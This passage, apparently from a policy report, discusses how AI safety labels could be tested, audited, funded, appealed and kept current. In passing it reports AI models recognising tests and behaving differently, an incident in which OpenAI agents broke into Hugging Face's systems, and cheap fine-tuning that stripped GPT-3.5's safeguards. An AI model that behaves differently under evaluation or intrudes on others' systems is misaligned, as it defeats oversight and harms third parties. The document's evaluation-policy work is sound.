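Some AI schemes still lack independent testing. The AI Energy Score, for example, relies on developers' own measurements of closed models, much as Energy Star relied on manufacturers' figures before 2010.

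### Public criteria, secret questions

A label's criteria have to be public so that developers know what to aim for and buyers know what the label means. For a refrigerator, the whole test can be public too, because knowing the test conditions does not improve the refrigerator's performance. But an AI model can learn the answers to a published test during training without getting better at anything else. This can happen by accident, since developers train models on text from the web, where people post and discuss test questions.

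Suppose a label requires a model to answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and a model can answer 60% of questions of that kind when it hasn't seen them before. If it has seen 300 of the questions with their answers, it gets those 300 right and 60% of the other 700, so it passes with 720 correct answers, or 72%.

To guard against models that have learned the answers, testers usually use a held-out test set, whose questions they never publish, such as AILuminate's hidden prompts. They can also publish a practice set of the same kind and difficulty, then compare the two scores. A model that scores 72% on 1,000 practice questions and 60% on 1,000 hidden ones has almost certainly learned some of the practice answers, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points.

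Hidden test questions can leak when a closed model is tested, because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A contract can forbid recording, but the tester can't easily check that the developer complies. The tester can instead replace some or all of the questions after each round.

Results are harder to reproduce when test questions are kept secret or rotated. Outsiders cannot repeat a test without its questions, or spot errors in its answer key. After a rotation, even the tester may not know whether a lower score comes from a worse model or harder questions. If a model's score falls from 82% in spring to 78% in autumn, the tester can run an old, unchanged model on both sets. If that model also drops by four points, the new questions are probably harder. The tester must be able to download and keep this reference model, because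 a developer might change or withdraw a model that it hosts.

A label body that keeps its test questions secret can recover most of the lost openness by publishing each set once it is retired. Before the test, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the set, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. Outsiders can later recompute the code to confirm that the published questions are the ones the tester used. Until the questions are published, the label body can give them to a second competent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement to check whether it gets the same result.

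### When a model recognises the test

AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes this, drawing on the evaluation group's earlier work with OpenAI. When that happens, a certificate based on the test describes only how the model behaves under test.

As with capability tests, this weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 independent prompts, the earlier calculation puts its true rate at 0.1% or less, but only for situations in which the model behaves as it does in the test. Another 10,000 prompts of the same kind would make the figure more precise but no more relevant to ordinary use.

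Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, so a signed declaration that a car contained no such software would at least have exposed the company to a charge of lying. An AI model can behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so an honest developer could sign a similar declaration and be wrong. Evidence from real use, such as monitoring logs and incident records, serves the same purpose for a model as a road test does for a car. Only the developer holds most of that evidence, so an assessor needs access to the company as well as to the model.

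### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much an audit of a leading AI company can establish. Its four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an audit could establish at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The last column below lists what could be stated on a label at each level.

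| Level | Basis of the audit | What a label could claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on information from the company | This version met the criteria on this date, if the company's information was accurate |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-wide risks | The company's main claims about its systems and practices match the internal evidence examined |
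| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, covering the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | The company as a whole met the criteria, barring a determined effort to deceive the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception | The company meets the criteria now and is not hiding a significant breach |

Energy Star's old process would not have reached even AAL-1, because most products had no third-party review. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level that AI assessments had reached by January 2026. They recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because neither the technical tools nor the organisational arrangements exist. Auditors therefore cannot yet support a label that assures the public a company is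 not concealing dangerous behaviour.

The paper argues for auditing whole companies because product tests miss some risks. For example, a thief could steal an unreleased model, or staff could use it without the safeguards that customers get. Many of the paper's contributors would gain from wider auditing because they work for organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that assess AI companies. That does not make the levels less useful, but it is a reason for someone else to decide how much auditing the law should require.

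A label that used the levels would have to print the level next to the grade. Otherwise a company graded A on evidence it selected itself would look the same as one graded A after an auditor searched its records.

### What evaluators are allowed to see

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Such access is of little use without enough time to review the material. The promises followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three outside researchers, two of them from the non-profit evaluator METR, investigated it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they began with two days on site and ended with six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis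 to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
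|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
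| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Right to explain limits | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how limits affect its conclusions | Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

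The details of METR's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

METR has the broadest access of the three. The main practical difference between them is who chooses the evidence. Suppose a company has 1,000 records of unusual behaviour by its models, ten of them serious. An assessor who reads 300 at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 300, the assessor may find none, even if every record is genuine.

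Conversations with staff also matter because employees can point an assessor to records that nobody thought to request. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

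On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo considers its access to OpenAI too limited for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". METR's work at OpenAI is also narrow, as it begins with a single large training run.

Anthropic does not give everyone the terms it gives METR. It is developing three tiers, and METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. SecureBio therefore has less freedom to publish than Apollo and Transluce have with OpenAI.

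METR also has no access to customer data, though records of how customers use a model would be some of the best evidence of whether it behaves the same outside tests. Customers have good reasons not to want strangers reading their conversations, but a company could let evaluators run agreed searches on its servers and take away only the totals.

### Who pays

Manufacturers pay for most product testing, including tests for the EU Ecolabel. This works reasonably well when a laboratory follows a fixed procedure and reads a meter, because the customer has little room to influence the result. People who assess AI systems have to decide what to look for, how hard to look and how serious a finding is, so wanting to keep the client can affect their work even without fraud.

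In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They note that many AI assessors are small, so losing a single large client would hurt them. Staff may also own shares in an AI company they used to work for, or hope to get a job at one they assess.

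Anthropic accepts the objection but will still pay the consulting firm Accenture to assess it, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue, so it could survive losing the contract more easily than a small non-profit could. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose other work if it wrote a damaging report on a leading model, much as Andersen would have lost other work if it had written a critical audit of Enron.

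METR protects its independence by taking no money from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's independence is less clear because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

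Donations would not cover regular audits of every large developer. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

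An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, provides some evidence that such a change works. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so payment alone may not explain the improvement. Smoke from a chimney is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI company's safeguards.

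Contributors to a voluntary fund could leave, or agree among themselves to keep it small. Government funding removes that risk, but political priorities change, and Energy Star only narrowly survived in 2025. A compulsory charge on developers, with an independent body choosing the assessors, would combine stable funding with the separation that Koivula and Tlaie want. Anthropic and OpenAI both currently choose their own assessors, and until such a system exists, the most useful rule is probably to forbid developers from doing so.

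### Publication and appeals

Assessors and developers have argued most about what assessors can publish. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express) that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports. Both companies are reasonably worried about trade secrets, but the details they most want to protect, such as how they trained a model, can be the ones an outsider needs to judge its risk.

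A label reduces this conflict because it requires much less disclosure than a report. The developer can redact the evidence as long as it can't redact the result. A notice that a company failed the criterion on protecting its models from theft reveals no trade secret, provided it doesn't describe the weakness. The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models would be acceptable in a label scheme limited to released products, but not in one that claimed to cover internal-only models.

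OpenAI also restricts what assessors can publish from conversations with its staff. Apollo can use what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing an employee's mistake as fact. It also lets OpenAI delay the publication of a true but awkward statement, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things.

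A developer that can delay an assessor's report without limit can in effect veto it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors give developers time to fix problems before publication. Researchers who find security flaws in software commonly allow such a period, often 90 days, so that users can be protected before attackers learn of the flaw. A label body could allow the same period before a report is published, but should withhold or suspend the label in the meantime. Once the developer has fixed the problem, the assessor has to test the changed system.

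A developer that is judged not to meet the criteria needs a way to challenge the result. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, requires appeals to be decided by people who took no part in the original decision. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

Under OpenAI's terms, by contrast, Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep a finding from it. But the Foundation oversees OpenAI, and a label scheme would need an appeal body with no stake in the result, perhaps the standards body proposed in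 the United States.

The most common request will probably be for a retest, and a careless rule on retests can let through systems that don't meet the threshold. As calculated earlier, a chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.15% has about a 9% chance of getting an Excellent grade on AILuminate, for which the limit is 0.1%. If its developer can take the test five times and keep the best result, the chance rises to about 38%. Combining the results of all five tests would cut the chance to well below 1%. Retest results should therefore be combined with the earlier ones, unless the appeal shows that the first test was faulty.

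Outsiders who believe a label was awarded wrongly should also be able to appeal. Under Energy Star, complaints from rivals led the Department of Energy to challenge how LG had tested some of its refrigerators. Customers and researchers could contest an AI service's label in the same way if the certificate lists the exact version and settings the assessor tested.

### Is the tested model the one in service?

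A developer could pass every test and then serve a different model, whether by mistake, to save money or because it has released an update. Customers cannot see the change, since the displayed name may stay the same.

If a model is publicly downloadable, anyone can check that their copy is the one that was tested. The tester computes a hash of the model's files and prints it on the certificate. If the hash of the copy matches, the files are identical. The hash does not cover the instructions and filters used with the model in a deployed system, so a certificate for the system needs hashes of those too.

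When a company runs the model on its own servers, customers never receive the files. The tester can instead open ordinary customer accounts, send the service the same prompts as in the official test and compare the answers. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the answers will not match word for word and the tester has to compare patterns over many of them. Suppose the certified version refused 98% of 1,000 prompts and the live service refuses 95% of them. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the two were the same, but with only 100 prompts each it could easily be chance.

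*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the model files Meta had published, and found a measurably different pattern in 11 of the services. A host may have compressed the model to run it more cheaply or changed a setting, so a difference does not prove deception. But either change could affect whether the service still meets the criteria.

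Testers should use accounts that do not identify them as testers, or the provider could give them special treatment. The Volkswagen case shows why this control is needed. It is like buying a refrigerator from a shop instead of asking the manufacturer for a sample. The weakness of this control is that two models can behave alike on the test prompts and differently on other prompts.

A more direct method uses secure hardware. Some AI processors can measure the software they load and sign a record of it with a key built into the chip. If the record includes the model's hash, the tester can check that a given server is running the certified files. The tester then has to trust the chip's manufacturer but not the developer's word. A large service runs on thousands of processors, so the tester would check a random sample of requests. If the provider sent 5% of requests to an uncertified model, 60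 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The developer would have to build these signed records into its service, and the records would have to cover filters and instructions as well as the model.

For now, a label body could require developers to give each version of a deployed system its own identifier, show customers that identifier and keep a dated log of changes. An assessor with inside access could compare the log with the company's release records, while testers used anonymous accounts to check the service from outside. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring for the same purpose, because an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

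## Revising criteria and renewing labels

A label can go out of date even if the product stays the same, because rivals improve, the test no longer distinguishes between products, or attackers learn new methods. ISO therefore requires label bodies to review their criteria within a set period, taking account of new technologies, products, environmental information and regulations. They can hold the review early if something urgent happens, and they do not have to change the criteria as a result.

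EU Ecolabel criteria usually last three to five years, which gives manufacturers time to recover the cost of redesigning a product. According to the European Commission, a company can use the label only until the criteria expire, so one that qualifies 40 months into a four-year period must renew after eight months. This arrangement suits paint, but an AI certificate also needs its own end date, counted from the test, because the product changes faster than the criteria.

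### How the energy label filled up

The EU's appliance label had A as its top grade when it began in the 1990s. As refrigerators improved, the EU added A+ and A++, and in 2010 it allowed A+++ for several kinds of appliance. Adding grades at the top spared manufacturers from having their A-rated models downgraded to C. Meanwhile, minimum standards removed the worst models from sale. From July 2012 ordinary new refrigerators had to reach A+, the third-highest grade on a scale that ran down to D. A shopper could easily mistake A+ for an excellent result, although it was the lowest grade allowed.

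The extra grades also weakened the label's effect. In an experiment published in 2012, Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen found that people choosing televisions gave less weight to energy efficiency and more to price when the scale continued above A.

A 2017 regulation restored the A to G scale. The new labels reached shops on 1 March 2021 for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and that September for lamps. A model that had been rated A+++ could become a B or lower even though its electricity use had not changed.

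Much of the burden came from the changeover. Suppliers had to provide both old and new labels from November 2020, and shops had 14 working days to swap them. Test methods changed for some appliances, so manufacturers had to retest those appliances and shoppers could not directly compare old and new consumption figures. The two scales also coexisted for years, since tumble dryers kept the A+++ scale until July 2025.

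The regulation includes rules to prevent a repeat. A new scale should start with class A empty, or with both A and B empty if regulators expect rapid progress, and most models should take at least ten years to reach A. The Commission must consider rescaling once 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B combined, if further progress is likely. Regulators could use the empty top grades and the sales trigger for an AI label, but they could not expect a scale to last ten years.

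### The EU's line at 10²⁵ operations

Training compute is the best example of the problem, because lawmakers have already set thresholds for it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess risks, test the model against hostile use, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, as *Neu*, a German trade article from Digital Magazin, explains. Below that threshold, the main duties are documentation and compliance with copyright law. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

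When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission said the 10²⁵ threshold would capture the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold therefore reflected how advanced models were at the time, and nobody had shown that models became dangerous at that level of compute.

Its meaning has drifted since, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by fitting capability scores (C) to training compute (F):

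C = k log F + b.

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b rises as methods improve. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later.

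The Act became law in mid-2024. With sixfold gains each year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations at that time would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations after two and a half years, just above the threshold for a general-purpose model. A new model trained with 10²⁵ operations would by then score about 0.75 points higher on Ho and colleagues' scale than one trained with the same compute in mid-2024, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its much stronger o3.

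The sixfold figure is a central estimate. Estimates for individual model families ranged from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year, so the two-year figure could be anywhere from 10²⁶ down to 4 × 10²². The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test.

Developers' own figures suggest that the drift is real. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at that number, so a law meant for the most advanced models could miss some of them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many used considerably less,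 and notes that the count includes later stages of training. A commenter there points out that if only "most" models fell below the threshold, the largest may have used more.

Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that the training compute threshold for large developers be lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. But if training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

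To single out the leading models, regulators would have to raise the threshold as developers build larger ones, but to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, they would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. A fixed threshold gradually fails at both, since it covers more and more ordinary models while missing capable ones trained with less compute. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

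### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which models to test, because a developer can work out the total compute before training starts, while a capability test can only be run once there is a model to test. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A regulator can check that estimate against purchase records and electricity use, and poor test performance cannot lower it.

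The filter also saves money. Suppose developers release 200 models a year above a low threshold, a short test costs €20,000 and a full examination costs €500,000. Fully examining every model would cost €100 million. If the short test picks out ten for full examination, the total is €9 million. The threshold should be low because a short test on a harmless model costs its developer only €20,000, while a dangerous model that escapes testing could do the public far more damage.

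Small models trained on the answers of larger ones need a separate rule. They can acquire much of the larger model's ability with few training operations of their own, and Ho and colleagues excluded them from their estimate for this reason. A label body could require a short test of any model derived from a model above the threshold.

Exceeding the compute threshold should lead only to a test. A label that certified "trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations" would be accurate and easy to check, but buyers would probably read it as a statement about safety.

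### A capability score that keeps rising

A threshold could instead use a capability score, which measures the result of training directly. The best-known general scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which applies the method in Ho and colleagues' paper. The method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

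1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because the benchmarks have some models in common, the method can place all the models and benchmarks on one scale, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The paper used 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

The formula also explains why a single test eventually stops separating the leading models. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on the paper's scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, if the best model scores 50% today, the best would score 90% in a year and 99% in two. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, have risen similarly. The best was 43.9% in 2020, 86.4% in 2023 and 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly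 score above 93%, and developers have stopped reporting the results. A pass mark of 85% on MMLU, which only one model would once have met, would now exclude almost none of the leading models.

The index avoids this by adding harder tests, but any fixed threshold on it still goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. At that pace, models pass a threshold set 10 points above today's best score in about nine months. In October 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a score of 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, had scored 174, only two points below a threshold set 10 points above Fable 5.1's score (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

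The pace can change too. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR studied Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole index rose at twice its earlier rate, models would pass the line in a little over four months.

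The scale of the scores also changes. The fitted scores have no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues used one benchmark, WinoGrande, to set both. In 2026 Epoch AI adopted a new statistical model that estimates uncertainty better (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A label that used a score would have to name the version of the index, and its issuer would have to rescore some old models whenever the method changed.

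A single score is also a poor measure of any particular danger. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that used images, so two models with the same score can have quite different abilities. The index is therefore more useful for deciding when to retest for dangerous skills than for deciding whether a model has them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in November 2026. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with a lower figure being better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected that loss does not register the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Figures that Kaplan gave for OpenAI's models, relayed by IT之家's *Anthropic 回应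 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, bear this out:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan prefers to combine capability scores with outside auditors and direct tests, such as whether a model can evade monitoring.

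### Expiry dates, indexing and triggers

The table shows how far the two measures would move between reviews at the rates above.

| Time between reviews | Fall in compute needed for the same result | Rise in the best index score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 3.5 points |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 7 points |
| 1 year | 6 times | 14 points |
| 2 years | 36 times | 28 points |
| 4 years | about 1,300 times | 56 points |

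A fixed expiry date is simple and lets developers plan. Four years is clearly too long for AI, and even one year can be too long. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed an update that October. But every revision takes work, and the EU Ecolabel's procedure, with two working-group meetings and a reply to every comment, could not run every six months.

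Indexing moves the threshold by formula, without a new decision. A compute threshold could start at 10²⁵ and be divided by six each year. The formula is predictable, but it relies on an estimate of how fast efficiency improves, which may be badly wrong. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the threshold after two years would be a quarter of what it should be. Dividing by six each year would also bring the threshold down to 10²³ in about two years and seven months, where it would cover practically every general-purpose model. Indexing to the market has the same faults as any relative threshold, such as the AI Energy Score's recalculated stars.

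Waiting for a trigger before revising criteria avoids needless revisions, provided the trigger is reliable. Ho and colleagues simulated a trigger designed to detect a sudden acceleration in capability. It usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. An alarm that unreliable can justify a review but should not change a threshold automatically. The same caution applies to the trend-break rule for AI research.

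The most workable arrangement combines a short expiry with triggers. Certificates could last six months and criteria one year, with an earlier review if:

- a model below the compute line matched the score of one above it;
- most leading models scored near the top of a required test;
- a serious incident involved a labelled system;
- someone published an attack or a way of using models that made the old results unreliable.

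The second trigger may come up often. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that developers justify releases partly by citing limits on what their models can do, and suggests testing models on unsolved problems rather than on existing benchmarks. Such problems have no answers to leak, but each can serve as a test only until someone solves it.

### Changes that should void a label

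ISO makes licence holders report any change that would affect whether the product still meets the criteria. For AI, a label body would have to spell out which changes those are, and the answer depends on what the label covers:

| Change | Energy rating | Grade for harmful responses | Capability result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights (the model's parameters) | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| New tools, such as web search or running code | Retest | Retest | Retest |
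| New system instructions (standing orders to the model) | Quick check | Retest | Quick check |
| New filters or other safeguards | Quick check | Retest | Keep, if testers had switched safeguards off |
| New processors or compressed weights | Retest | Quick check | Quick check |

New instructions can raise energy use by making answers longer. Tools can increase capability because a model that can run code and see the error messages can correct its own attempts at an attack.

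A full retest after every change would be expensive. A chatbot updated every two weeks would have to answer AILuminate's 12,000 prompts 26 times a year, for a total of 312,000 answers. A quick check could use 1,000 fresh prompts and trigger a full test if five or more answers broke the rules. A system with a true violation rate of 0.1% would trigger a full test only about 0.4% of the time, while one that had worsened to 1% would do so 97% of the time. The check would catch a rise to 0.2% only about 5% of the time. Adding up the last ten checks would help, because a system with a true rate of 0.1% would rarely produce 20 violations in 10,000 answers.

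Any further training should void a model's grade for harmful responses, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the protection from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold may be a fair way to assign providers' duties, but it would be a bad rule for a safety label.

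A company that modifies a labelled model should have to apply for its own label, and it will need information from the original developer. EU law already has a similar rule for high-risk systems. If a substantial modification makes another company the provider, the original provider must share technical documents, disclose known failures and give access for testing, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

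### Suspension and the public register

Ecolabel programmes must publish their licences and have rules for suspending and withdrawing them. Suspension is temporary and gives the holder a chance to correct a fault, while withdrawal ends the right to use the label. ISO also requires a procedure for withdrawing a licence from a holder that breaks the law in making or selling the product. Anyone who believes a labelled product fails the EU Ecolabel's criteria can send a complaint form to the European Commission.

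When the possible harm from an AI system is serious, the label body should suspend its grade before questioning the developer. If a new jailbreak defeats a chatbot's safeguards against helping with weapons, the body should suspend the grade that day, without waiting for a hearing. A delay in resolving a question about a chatbot's energy rating does little damage, so the developer could have a month to explain.

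A label is easier to suspend on an online AI service than on an appliance, where the sticker stays on after the sale. The service can display a badge that loads from the label body's register and changes as soon as the entry does. The entry should give the exact version and settings, the test date, the version of the criteria, the level of assurance and the current status. The register should also distinguish labels that expired from those withdrawn for a failure, and keep old entries visible. Otherwise a developer could lose a label in March, earn it again with a new version in May and appear never to have failed.

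Software that buys AI services automatically could check the register before each contract, or even each day. Downloaded models are harder to deal with, because withdrawing their label stops sellers from advertising it but doesn't stop the copies from working. A label for downloadable models should therefore cover only properties likely to hold after release.

### When a limit should move

Regular tightening suits energy limits because better technology makes stricter limits achievable. If the average model needs 1 watt-hour for a task this year and 0.5 next year, a limit of 0.8 watt-hours will no longer distinguish efficient models from average ones.

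A limit on risk should reflect how much harm the public will accept. That amount does not rise just because every developer's newest model is more dangerous, or fall because one developer has built a safer one. The limit should therefore stay fixed, while the capability threshold derived from it should change with the evidence. Suppose a regulator accepts $30 million of additional harm a year, and a model would lead to 1,000 extra attacks a year, each with a 4% chance of doing $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $40 million, so the model needs extra safeguards. If companies then fix the flaws that the attacks exploit and the chance drops to 1%, the expected harm falls to $10 million and the regulator can relax the safeguards, although neither the model nor the limit has changed.

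Evidence can also justify lowering the level of skill at which safeguards begin. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that the browser's makers had written but users had not yet received, so faster delivery of fixes would be a reason to raise the level again. A growing service may also need a stricter limit, even if competing services do not change. A chatbot that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of risky requests gives 1,000 such answers a day if it receives a million risky requests a day, and 10,000 if it receives ten million.

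Developers will often ask for a higher capability threshold because most new models have crossed the old one. That is a good reason to replace an outdated test, but not to relax the safeguards. A label body could require anyone who proposes a looser threshold to publish evidence that attacks have become less harmful or defences have improved. It should review that evidence often, because the best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones in cybersecurity by only six or seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart. A threshold that relies on one company controlling access may protect people for little longer than that.

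## What labels change for users, buyers and regulators

Most people who see an AI label will never read its criteria, so its effect depends on how they respond to the mark or grade. Two experiments have studied this response in ordinary users. Governments, insurers and courts can give a label more force than users can, and some proposals would require the most advanced models to pass a test before they are sold.

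### Choosing a model by its energy grade

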